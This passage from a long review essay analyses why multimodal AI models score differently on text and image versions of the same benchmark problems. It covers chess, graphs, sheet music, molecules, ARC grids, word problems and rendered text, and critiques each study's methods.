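Random variation, by contrast, adds disagreement that has nothing to do with images. The models ran at their default settings, so many would sometimes give different answers to the same text if asked twice. Running the text version twice would measure how much disagreement this causes. Comparing different models can't replace that test. GPT and Claude models agreed with one another on 64% to 75% of the text problems, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are accurate enough on text that their answers would match 68% of the time even if they were independent.

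### Does each version contain enough?

A picture of a chessboard lacks some of the facts that FEN records. It doesn't show whether the king has moved and returned, which would rule out castling, or whether the last move allows an en passant capture. In SEAM's pictures, a reader who knows the convention can tell whose turn it is, because Tang and colleagues turn the board around when Black is to move.

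Tang and colleagues acknowledge the missing rights but say they matter for only a very small minority of items. This is plausible, since finding a piece that attacks two others doesn't depend on castling or en passant. In the legal-move task, the right option will occasionally be a castling move, but a reader of the board could still find it by ruling out the other three. The extra information also favours FEN, so it can't explain why GPT-5 did better from the boards. Still, Tang and colleagues don't count these items, though they easily could, since FEN records both rights in separate fields. Retesting the models without those fields would also show whether they matter.

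The reverse is true of graphs, where only the drawing has a layout. None of the graph questions is about positions, so both versions are sufficient for the task, and the layout affects only how hard the drawing is to read.

Sufficiency is most doubtful for music, because the images may be too small. Tang and colleagues state that all images are 400 × 400 pixels, but their appendix gives 600 × 600 for music. The tunes have 24 to 48 bars. Printed four bars to a line, a 48-bar tune fills twelve staves, leaving about 33 pixels of height for each in a 400-pixel image. If the five lines of a staff take up half of that, neighbouring notes such as G and A are about 2 pixels apart, or about 3 in a 600-pixel image. In ABC, G and A are different letters however long the tune is.

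A person who enlarges the image may just be able to see a difference of 2 or 3 pixels, but counting every G in 48 bars this way would be slow and error-prone. GPT-5's score of 34.3% on sheet music could therefore reflect the size of the image as well as the model's ability to read notes. Scores from musicians working from the same images would help separate the two, but Tang and colleagues report none.

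### Are a matrix and a drawing equally explicit?

As in IsoBench, a reader of the matrix doesn't have to trace any lines. SEAM's graphs have 6 to 9 nodes and 5 to 20 edges, so a simple program would need up to 360 comparisons (2*mn*, as counted earlier) to match the lines to the circles in the image. A matrix makes it especially easy to visit nodes level by level, because each row shows all of a node's neighbours.

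The wrong options add to the difference. The cycle and path-existence tasks use directed graphs, and one wrong option is a route that would work if the edges had no direction. A reader who misses a single arrowhead in the drawing may choose it. The matrix shows direction by the row and column of each 1, which a reader can also misread, but they don't have to find a small mark where several lines may meet.

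The matrix is therefore more explicit than the drawing, but that alone can't explain the size of the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 39.4% from the drawings and GPT-5 scored 68.4% from the same ones, which means many of the drawings Claude failed on were legible.

GPT-5's scores on graphs are also strange: 79.1% from the matrix, 68.4% from the drawing and 99.9% from both. If the errors on the two versions were independent, always picking the better of the two answers would score only 93.4%. The model may have used the drawing and the matrix to check each other step by step. But Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.4% from the matrix alone, so the matrix contains enough information to solve the problems. Three GPT-5 models of very different sizes all scored between 76.8% and 79.1% from the matrix and at least 99.0% from both.

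It is reasonable to suspect a fault in the test when the smallest model nearly matches the largest. Tang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens and counted a response as wrong if they could not extract an option from it. If the GPT-5 models often ran out of tokens on one kind of matrix problem, the text scores would be too low and the graph gap too small. The saved responses for each task would show whether this happened.

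The other notations make different information explicit. In chess, FEN lists the pieces but does not state their positions relative to one another. Two pieces in the same column may be far apart in the string, and a reader has to expand the digits in each row into empty squares to see that they line up, whereas the board shows this directly. Readers of either version still have to work out which pieces attack which, and this may be why the average gap in chess is close to zero.

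ABC notation writes each note as a letter, so counting the Gs in a tune is largely a search for that letter. On a staff, the reader first has to work out each note's name from its position. SMILES also writes out each carbon, while chemical diagrams usually leave carbons unlabelled, with each unmarked corner or line end standing for one. Rings are easier to see in the diagram, because a reader of SMILES has to find the two atoms that share a number.

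*MolSight* (2026) gives some evidence on how hard the diagrams are to convert. General vision-language models did badly at writing the SMILES string for a pictured molecule, but specialised recognition programs did much better, so the pictures contained structure that the general models missed. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model could reach high agreement by translating between the versions, which they say is always possible in SEAM. For molecules, most of these models would first have to get much better at translating.

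### How tokenizers split the notations

Tokenization can also make text less clear to a model. Tokenizers learn common character sequences mostly from ordinary writing, so they often split specialised notation in ways that ignore its rules. In FEN, a tokenizer may merge `PP`, which represents two adjacent white pawns, into a single token. In SMILES, it may join the opening bracket of a side branch to the atom that follows.

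Tang and colleagues give an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to count the carbons in this molecule:

```
Nc1nccc(Oc2cc(F)ccc2F)c1I
```

Each of the 11 lowercase `c`s is a carbon in a ring. The tokenizer grouped them into six tokens, such as `ccc` and `cc`. The model counted 7 carbons from the text and 11 from the diagram. Tang and colleagues attribute the error to the tokenizer, but counting one carbon per token would have given 6, not 7. The grouping may have made counting harder without determining the specific answer.

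They also argue that text has the smallest advantage where tokenizers damage the notation most. They found severe problems in FEN and SMILES, fewer in ABC, and hardly any in matrices, which consist mostly of commas, zeros and ones. The average gaps rise in that order, from about 0 in chess to 19.4 points in graphs, but GPT-5's gap is larger in chemistry than in graphs. There are only four fields, so the order could also come from how explicit each notation is, since a matrix lists every edge but a reader of FEN has to work out the relations between pieces.

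Tang and colleagues tested the explanation by forcing the tokenizer to treat every FEN character separately. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 54.0% on chess, compared with 54.2% before. They suggest that the benefit of a clearer division was cancelled out because the model had learned FEN with the old one. *ChessQA* (2025) supports the second part of this account, noting that FEN is so common online that models have almost certainly been trained on it. Training a model from the start with separated characters would test the idea.

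Two other results favour the simpler reading, that tokenization matters little for these chess tasks. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) compared ordinary FEN, FEN with spaces and a board drawn in text characters, and a Qwen2.5 model initially performed about equally well on all three. In *ChessArena* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a third model reproduced the positions of the pieces from FEN with high accuracy but then had trouble choosing good moves.

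If tokenization does damage the text, a gap near zero in chess could hide two poor readings of the same position.

### Tests of rotation, colour and resolution

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that line thickness, fonts and node placement could affect a model, but argue that their results hold when the images change. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points when they altered the resolution, 3.1 points when they removed the colour, and 1.9 points when they turned the image upside down. They infer that models respond to the images' content rather than to superficial features.

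These tests cover too little to support the claim for all of SEAM. Tang and colleagues ran them only on Qwen2.5-VL models, changing the resolution and colour of chess boards and rotating molecules. They did not redraw any graphs with a different layout or enlarge any sheet music, although graphs and music have the largest average gaps. A chess board at 400 pixels has squares almost 50 pixels wide, so every piece may stay recognisable after a change in resolution that could make a 48-bar tune unreadable.

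Stable accuracy also doesn't show that a model reads the images well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 38.9% from chess boards, only about 14 points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.6%, which makes its stability more informative. Tests of the final answer can't determine what the vision encoder loses from these images.

### Later tests with standard notations

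Later work on chess also finds that board images and FEN give similar results. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), two Qwen3-VL models performed worse than random legal moves, whether they received a board or FEN. After training on the same million puzzles, a vision-language model that read boards and a text model that read FEN reached similar accuracy on the test puzzles (40.9% for the text model) and failed in similar ways. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains models to imitate chess students, compared a text-only model with one that also received a picture of the board. They scored 0.536 and 0.537, as expected when the text already specifies the position.

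*Musical Score Understanding Benchmark* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,800 open-ended questions about 150 complete scores, given to models as ABC text or as PDFs. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.4% correctly from ABC and 23.4% from the PDFs. The PDFs were clean exports from notation software, so SEAM's small images are probably not the only reason that models do badly on sheet music.

The two versions are not equally explicit, though. The ABC text numbers every bar, while the PDF prints a number only at the start of each line or segment, and three of the four difficulty levels include questions that require finding a particular bar. But the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is largest, at 43 points, at the first level, which doesn't involve finding bars, so the numbering doesn't seem to explain it. Questions at that level cover such things as the title, key and tempo, which the ABC header lists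 by name. A reader of the PDF has to work out the key from the sharps or flats, but the title is normally printed at the top, so the header can't explain every error either.

Models may have earned some of their PDF scores without reading the music. Qwen3-4B, a small text model, averaged 26% when given only the title of the piece, while the best model averaged 24.2% from the PDFs. The title-only figures seem to come from a smaller set of questions, so the comparison is rough. Dai and colleagues call ABC a "structured upper-bound modality" and do not treat it as equivalent to the printed score. Their claim is more cautious than the one Tang and colleagues make for SEAM, and it fits the evidence better.

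*MuSP-Bench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and Miao, 2026) adds recordings and MIDI, a digital record of which notes to play and when. On its 490 questions about classical piano and orchestral works, leading models had substantial trouble with scores and even more with audio. Among other tests of consistency, *Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares text with images of text, and *XModBench* (2025) covers text, images and audio.

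*TokenSwap* compares its results with SEAM's for the eight models tested in both. If the text–image gap measured one general weakness in vision, models with a large gap on one test should tend to have a large gap on the other. The models' accuracy on the two tests was strongly correlated, at 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images, but the correlation between their gaps was −0.03. *TokenSwap* suggests that the two tests therefore capture different aspects of the gap. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.7, so the gaps could still be strongly correlated, either positively or negatively.

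## When does the image hold more than the text, or make it easier to use?

Most of the text versions described so far had an advantage because someone had already extracted structure from the picture. But a text version can also leave out information. If a caption mentions a graph without giving the values on its axes, even a perfect solver may do worse with the text. A text can also keep all the information but be harder to use. Writing out a two-dimensional grid one row at a time, for example, makes it harder to find which cell lies below which.

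### Captions and recognised text

*MULTI*, a test by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), has more than 18,000 questions from Chinese exams, and about 40% of the questions have images. To measure what the images contribute, the researchers replaced them with captions from BLIP-2, an older captioning model, or with any characters the program EasyOCR recognised in them. The table shows the percentage of points that five models earned on questions with a single image.

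| Model | No image | Caption | Recognised text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 52.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.4 | 43.5 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 18.5 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4V | 11.3 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 46.9 |

All five models did best with the image. Zhu and colleagues explain that captions usually miss details, recognised text lacks spatial information, and some images contain no text. For example, if a triangle has sides labelled 3, 4 and 5, the recognised text might be "3 4 5", without showing which side each number labels.

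Some of these differences reflect refusals. The prompt instructed models to decline if they had too little information, and the GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 models often did so when the image was missing, which lowered their scores. GPT-4V scored only 1.9% with recognised text, although random guessing would score about 21%. GPT-4o's 20.5-point advantage from images over captions may therefore partly reflect refusals rather than information missing from the captions. Open models declined less often, so Qwen2-VL-72B's 4.9-point advantage is probably a better estimate of what the captions left out. A better captioning model might reduce this advantage.

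### Questions about documents

Text recognition should work better on a document page than on an exam diagram, since most of the page is usually words. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same documents as page images, as recognised text, or as both. The documents came from a company's support articles, which have many screenshots and diagrams, and from MMLongBench-Doc, a public set of reports, papers and manuals. The table shows accuracy in percent when the models received whole documents of up to 50 pages.

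| Model | Support articles: text | image | both | MMLongBench-Doc: text | image | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.4 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 51.1 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.4 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3 | 67.9 | 73.4 | 59.9 | 68.6 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.5 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 64.2 |

The text–image gap was negative in all eight comparisons, and it stayed negative in all eight when the models received only the pages with the evidence. In that second setting, it reached −15.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the support articles. A negative gap is unsurprising for the support articles, because the company's annotators had labelled 93.6% of the questions as needing visual evidence, alone or with text.

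Pottanigari and colleagues caution that part of the gap may come from errors in their text recognition, which they say is not state of the art. On three public tests, it recovered 97.0%, 88.1% and 81.5% of the words. These figures ignore where the words are, so a transcript could score 100% without preserving any of the layout. The researchers used text from only one recognition system to answer the questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from missed words and how much from lost layout and pictures. Correcting the transcripts by hand would eliminate missed words as a cause, but the layout and pictures would still be lost.

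Adding the recognised text to the images raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the support articles by 5.5 points. The text came from the same pages, so by the data processing inequality it can't have contained anything about the answers that the pages lacked. It may have made the words easier to use, or it may have restored small print lost when the image was resized. But adding the text lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on MMLongBench-Doc by 6.7 points.

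The image version can also leave out information. Each request could include at most 50 page images, so models given longer documents as images did not see the later pages. On MMLongBench-Doc, images raised GPT-5.4's score by 8.7 points when those documents were excluded and by 4.2 points when they were included.

### How far apart are vertical neighbours?

The text and image versions of a grid puzzle can hold the same content. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The usual text version, as in the prompts of *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), represents each cell's colour as an integer from 0 to 9, so converting between numbers and colours loses nothing. As with Simon's rectangle, though, one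 version can still take more work to use than the other.

Suppose a grid contains a vertical line of three cells with colour 4:

```
0 0 4 0 0
0 0 4 0 0
0 0 4 0 0
```

As a nested list, a common format for these puzzles, it becomes

```
[[0,0,4,0,0],[0,0,4,0,0],[0,0,4,0,0]]
```

Suppose also that the tokenizer makes every digit, comma and bracket a separate token. Horizontal neighbours are then 2 tokens apart. To get from one 4 to the 4 below it, a reader has to pass the rest of the row, the brackets and comma between the rows, and the start of the next row, which puts the second 4 exactly 12 tokens after the first. In a grid that is *n* cells wide, the distance between vertical neighbours is

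$$2n + 2$$

The distance is 22 tokens for a grid 10 cells wide and 62 for one 30 cells wide, the maximum in ARC. If the tokenizer merges the `],[` between rows into one token, the distance is 2*n*, which still grows with the width. Turning the grid on its side would keep the shape the same but put the three 4s in one row, each only 2 tokens from the next.

The distance itself need not be a problem, because a language model can compare distant tokens directly. But it has to find the token for the cell below, and the number of tokens to skip depends on the width of the grid, whereas in a picture the cell below is always adjacent.

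Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, argue that this difference affects which rules models find. When they swapped the rows and columns of a puzzle, the rules models found from images stayed essentially the same, while the rules they found from text could change significantly. The researchers base this on reading the models' answers and don't report how often it happened.

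Newer results suggest that models can often handle vertical relations in text. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,600 new text puzzles covering 16 concepts. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model overall, averaged 63.5%. It scored 73.4% on puzzles about above and below and 66.2% on puzzles about top and bottom, but only 40.3% on ordering and 33.3% on counting. This is evidence against the distance between rows being the main obstacle, because the puzzles about vertical position should then have been among the hardest. The study had no image version, so it doesn't show whether pictures would have made those puzzles easier.

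### Grid puzzles as text and as images

In direct comparisons, models have done much better with the text. An early study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), found that GPT-4V did substantially worse than text-only GPT-4 on ConceptARC. ConceptARC is a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside".

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three later models 480 ConceptARC puzzles and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. They judged whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended, fitted the examples through some other pattern, or didn't fit the examples. The table shows results for models that could run Python code. The rule columns are percentages of all puzzles, calculated from the study's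 detailed figures.

| Model | Correct grid: text | image | Intended rule: text | image | Other fitting rule: text | image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 28.5 | 18.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 57.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | 46.0 | 23.5 | 21.9 | 5.7 |

Without Python, none of the three scored above 7% from images. People scored 73.0% from images, so the images contain enough information to solve most of the puzzles.

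But the two versions required different work. In both cases, the models had to write the finished grid as a matrix of integers. With the text version, they could copy every cell the rule left unchanged. With the image, they had to work out the size of the grid and convert each colour to a number. Beger and colleagues report that the models had trouble recognising the grid's size and, when they could run code, often used computer vision software to help. o3's best image score was 53.3%, on the counting puzzles, whose answers are often small grids.

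Judging the rule instead of the grid removes much of this extra work. o3's text–image gap falls from 46.4 points to 17.3, and Gemini's from 54.6 to 22.5. Claude's falls only from 48.1 to 43.1, so most of its difficulty with the images came before it wrote out an answer.

The text version also contains patterns that the image lacks. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. Someone looking at the picture would be unlikely to find that rule, because colours have no numerical order. In a preliminary test on the original ARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as `!` and `?`. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They suggest the model had become too used to the digits in training.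 The symbols may also split into tokens differently, which they did not test.

Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that text leads models to count values while images lead them to notice connected shapes. For one puzzle, GPT-4o's rule from the text was to select the most frequent number, and its rule from the images was to keep the large connected blocks of colour. The results from Beger and colleagues don't show a large difference of this kind. Of the rules that fitted the examples, 29.8% were unintended when the puzzles were text and 27.0% when they were images. Beger and colleagues also warn that a misread image can produce a rule that merely looks like a shortcut.

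Zhang and colleagues tested where images help by having models state a rule and then apply it, varying which version of the puzzle the models saw at each step. The table shows accuracy in percent on 400 ARC puzzles.

| Model | Text for both steps | Images for the rule, text for the answer | Images for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
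| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that images are better for finding the rule and text is better for applying it. The second conclusion is well supported, since scores fell by between 7.25 and 20.5 points when the models applied the rule using images. The evidence for the first is weaker because models that applied a rule using text also received the example grids again as text. The models in the middle column had therefore seen the examples in both forms, while those in the left column had seen only text. The gain of 3 to 3.5 points, or 12 to 14 puzzles, could come from having two versions rather than from any advantage of images. Giving the examples in two text encodings would help to test this.

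### Advantages that cancel

When text helps on some problems and images help on others, the two advantages can cancel. If *b* is the share of problems that a model solves only from text and *c* is the share it solves only from images, then

$$\text{gap} = b - c, \qquad \text{share solved in one version only} = b + c$$

On the support articles, GPT-5.4 answered 19.7% of the 5,163 questions correctly in one version only. About 9% (roughly 470 questions) were correct only from text and about 11% (roughly 550) only from images, so these differences mostly cancelled out and left a gap of −1.6 points. This split is approximate because Pottanigari and colleagues averaged accuracy over repeated runs but used a single right-or-wrong label per question to count disagreements.

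Some of these disagreements could be chance, but probably not all. Pottanigari and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose between text and images from the question alone. On new documents, with the results of all four models combined, it chose images 26.8% of the time and scored 2.6 points higher than using text for everything. Using images for everything gained 4.1 points, so choosing them at random for 26.8% of the questions would have gained only about 1.1. The wording of a question therefore helps predict which version will work better.

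The advantages of image and text can also cancel out within a single problem. An image might help a model find the rule of a grid puzzle but make the answer harder to write, and the score for the finished grid would show only the net effect. Similar offsetting effects could explain the average gap of about zero for chess in SEAM, if models see lines of attack more easily on the board but identify the pieces more reliably from FEN.

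## What does a picture of the same words control for?

Most of the comparisons so far pair a text with something different, such as a drawing, a chessboard or a page of sheet music. Rendered text, a picture of the text itself, removes that difference. For the four-node graph, the image would show the characters "A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D" instead of circles and lines. Anyone who can read the letters then gets the same list of edges from both versions, so hidden preprocessing can't cause any remaining gap.

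When the image version is a picture of the same words, both versions state the same information equally explicitly. The legibility of the characters, the number of tokens they take up, and the way the model works out its answer can still differ.

### Word problems as text and as pictures

Sun and colleagues tested seven models on seven benchmarks using five input modes. The models received each question as text, as a picture, or as a picture with a typed instruction. In the other two modes, the model first transcribed the picture, then either solved the problem in the same answer or received its own transcript as a new text question.

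The largest gaps were on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the two-step mode in the last column.

| Model | Text | Picture of the text | Own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 |
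| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |

Only InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B scored clearly lower when the problems were shown as pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by almost 63 points, although both versions had the same words. The model could evidently read the pictures, because it scored 94.8% when given its own transcripts of them.

In other cases too, the form of the request must have changed how the models answered. Pixtral scored 51 points higher from its transcripts than from the original text, although a transcript can't contain more information about the answer than the text it copies. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the picture contained the whole request, but 4.5% when the instruction about marking the final answer was typed separately.

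### Effort as a third source of the gap

Sun and colleagues report answer lengths as evidence that models skip steps when given a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 618 characters for text problems and 32 for pictures, and Pixtral's averaged 115 and 23. In one problem, a hiker covers 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and wants to average 4 miles per hour over a 12-mile trail. Given the text, Qwen3-VL-8B worked out that she had one hour left for 6 miles and answered 6, but given the picture, it wrote only "12".

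The best evidence for this explanation is a training experiment. Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B solve GSM8K training problems in text form and kept the solutions with correct answers. They then trained the model to write the same solutions when given the problems as pictures. Its accuracy on the test problems rose from 30.71% to 92.72% with pictures and hardly changed with text. The vision encoder stayed frozen during training, so its output must already have contained enough information to solve most of the problems.

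This doesn't prove that short answers caused the gap. Training may also have taught the language model to read the encoder's output better. When Sun and colleagues trained only the vision encoder, accuracy from pictures still rose to 85.29%. Training another copy of the model on the same pictures with only the final answers would be a useful comparison. Asking the original model to show its working would be a simpler one. Sun and colleagues recommend such prompts but leave testing them to future work, and they acknowledge that their evidence is not fully causal.

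Sun and colleagues' analysis of 4,195 wrong answers is less convincing. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the mistakes on text and 16.7% on pictures, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that pictures don't impair a model's knowledge or logic. But the number of reasoning errors can rise even if their share stays the same. If a model makes 10 mistakes on text and 30 on pictures, and 40% are reasoning errors in both cases, its reasoning errors triple from 4 to 12. A misread digit could also count as a calculation error, because the instructions put any error involving numbers in that category.

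Even so, the length of the answers and the success of the training make effort a plausible third source of the text–image gap, along with missing information and poor perception. Effort is how much work the model does, and it can differ between two versions even when they are computationally equivalent in Simon's sense, meaning that they require the same amount of work.

Effort could therefore affect the gap in any paired benchmark, including those that use drawings. Researchers can check for this by comparing the length of a model's answers to each version. Tang and colleagues reduced the risk in SEAM by telling models to think step by step, though a model may not follow that instruction equally well for text and images.

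### Small print, handwriting and real pages

Two pictures of the same words can also produce very different scores. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font moved accuracy by up to 47 points, and that a handwriting-style font lowered it the most. Most models kept their accuracy when the resolution was halved, but did much worse below that.

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 1,500 questions, both as typed text and with the same text rendered as an image. Two-thirds of the questions also have an ordinary image, which the model receives with both versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 81.9% on typed questions and 80.3% on rendered ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8%, and NEO-9B-SFT, a small open model, fell from 59.5% to 28.5%.

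Many of these pictures are hard to read. By Liu and colleagues' counts for each font and size, 855 of the 1,500 questions use a handwriting-style font, 9-point type, or both. At their stated resolution, one point is about one pixel, so a lowercase "x" in 9-point Arial is about 5 pixels tall. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's gap was 3.1 points overall, but 9.2 with the handwriting-style font and 7.7 with 9-point type. The gap nearly disappeared with larger type or standard fonts.

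The two studies also give very different results for GPT-5.2 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap between its scores on the typed and image versions was 1.4 points in the tests by Sun and colleagues and 13.0 points on the VISTA-Bench questions that have no other image. The rendering probably explains part of the difference, but Liu and colleagues also selected harder questions for VISTA-Bench. GPT-5.2 scored about 9 points lower on the typed versions of those questions than on the typed questions used by Sun and colleagues.

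Liu and colleagues also used separate text-recognition programs to transcribe the pictures. The best program reduced the gap from 6.8 to 3.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 9.1 to 2.4 points for InternVL3.5-8B. They argue that the rest of the gap must involve more than recognition. But the remaining gap could also come from mistakes in the transcripts, which are likely with small or handwritten text. Checking the transcripts against the original questions would show how many contain mistakes.

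On pages from real research papers, the gap was reversed. GPT-5.2 answered 51.9% of questions correctly from the papers' text and 77.3% from images of the pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do well on these images because they have seen many such pages in training. But GPT-5.2 also scored about 70% on images rendered from the plain text, so the look of real pages explains only a small part of the gain. Missing figures can't explain the rest, because the rendered images lacked them too. The cause may be how the model handles very long text or how it answers.

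Results from Wikipedia screenshots are weaker evidence because the words in the screenshots differ from the typed text. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, several sentences in the screenshot don't match the typed passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy apparently fell from 97.5% to 71.7%, but the lower figure may be a copying error, because the appendix lists the same number, 71.69, for a different measure. With a typed instruction beside the screenshot, the model scored 85.5%.

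### Typeset mathematics

*VisTIRA* (Khaki, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,000 mathematics problems as text and as typeset images. GPT-5 scored 79.94% on the text and 73.94% on the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.19% and 58.77%.

This is not quite a rendered-text control, because the text version is raw LaTeX code. A fraction written as `\dfrac{12}{5}` in the text appears in the image as 12 above a line and 5 below it. GPT-4o also rewrote the code before typesetting and could have introduced small changes, although it was instructed not to alter the content.

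A separate text-recognition model transcribed the images, and GPT-5 scored 77.49% from the transcripts alone. Since the transcripts came from the same images, at least 3.5 points of GPT-5's 6-point gap probably reflect how it handled the images rather than information missing from them. The gap could come from poor reading, less effort, or both.

Khaki and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that larger models have smaller gaps. GPT-5's gap is larger than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, and two smaller models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, had gaps of only 2.2 and 1.1 points. Those two answered a random subset of 814 problems, so their gaps amount to about 18 and 9 problems. Qwen3-VL-2B also scored 86.5% on the text, well above GPT-5's score, which suggests that the prompts or scoring differed between the two tests.

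### Longer inputs

A picture of a sentence usually takes more tokens than the sentence, and models may do worse with longer inputs. Zhao, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Multi-Image Understanding in Vision and Language Models*, noticed this problem when they replaced screenshots of code and research papers with their text. Scores usually rose, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the text was easier to perceive or because it was shorter.

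*TokenSwap* tests this. Its benchmark has 1,516 MMLU questions in which pictures replace an average of 4.6 words or phrases. One control restored the original text and added a blank white image of the same size for each picture. A second control replaced each word with a picture of the written word. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the nine models.

| Model | Text | Text and blank images | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
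|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Blank images didn't change accuracy by more than 1 point for any of the nine models, so the extra tokens alone don't explain the gaps on these short questions. But a blank image is easy to ignore, and pictures of irrelevant text would better test whether models have trouble finding the useful tokens among many others. The result also may not apply to much longer inputs, such as the sets of up to 42 images that Zhao and colleagues used.

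### Is a picture of a thing equivalent to its name?

Seven of the nine models scored between 0.4 and 7.0 points lower with pictures of words than with text, and they lost considerably more with pictures of things. The other two, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OV-7B, lost almost as much with pictures of words as with pictures of things.

*TokenSwap* attributes the extra loss from pictures of things to poor recognition, which assumes that the pictures convey the same content as the words. A picture of a dog could stand for "dog", "terrier", "pet" or "animal", and it also shows a colour and a pose that the word "dog" doesn't specify, so neither version can be fully recovered from the other. *TokenSwap* acknowledges that perfect equivalence is impossible and requires only that the meaning can be recovered from the picture well enough to answer the question.

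Two people checked 213 of the pictures by choosing the intended word from four options, and were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. This test is easy because the wrong options were often unrelated. For example, one set of choices included "doubly linked list", "computers" and "Ethernets". If each picture independently has a 90% chance of being clear, only about 60% of five-picture questions will have all their pictures clear. Context would help with some of the remaining questions, and not every picture matters to the answer. Testing people on the complete questions would show how many are still solvable.

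How the researchers selected questions also affects the size of the gap. They kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly from the text, incorrectly with the chosen words deleted, and correctly when captions replaced the pictures. This favours questions in which the replaced words matter. When they filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, the ranking of the nine models stayed the same, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points and InternVL3-78B's from 25.8 to 30.5.

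The amount of reasoning a model does may matter less here than on GSM8K, because longer reasoning is of little use to a model that has misinterpreted a picture. Across all 42 models that *TokenSwap* tested, reasoning models had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. But asking ordinary models to think step by step did not reliably help. It widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for the 8B version.

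### What rendered text can't show about drawings

Tang and colleagues object that rendered text mainly tests character recognition. That is a good reason not to measure visual reasoning with it, but as a control it can still help explain a gap between text and image scores. Suppose a model answers 90% of graph questions correctly from typed edge lists, 84% from pictures of those lists, and 60% from drawings of the graphs. Hidden preprocessing can't explain the 6-point drop from typed lists to pictured ones, because both contain the same list. The further 24-point drop to drawings combines the effect of no longer having the edges already listed with any trouble the model has following lines, and the control can't separate the two.

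We also can't assume that the same 6-point loss occurs with the drawings. A drawing contains only a few letters, so a model may lose less from misreading them, or more if they are small and close to the lines. The model may also write more or less working for a drawing than for a picture of text. No gap on rendered text would show that the model can read and use printed words, but it could still be unable to trace a single edge.

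## How can failures of perception be separated from failures of reasoning?

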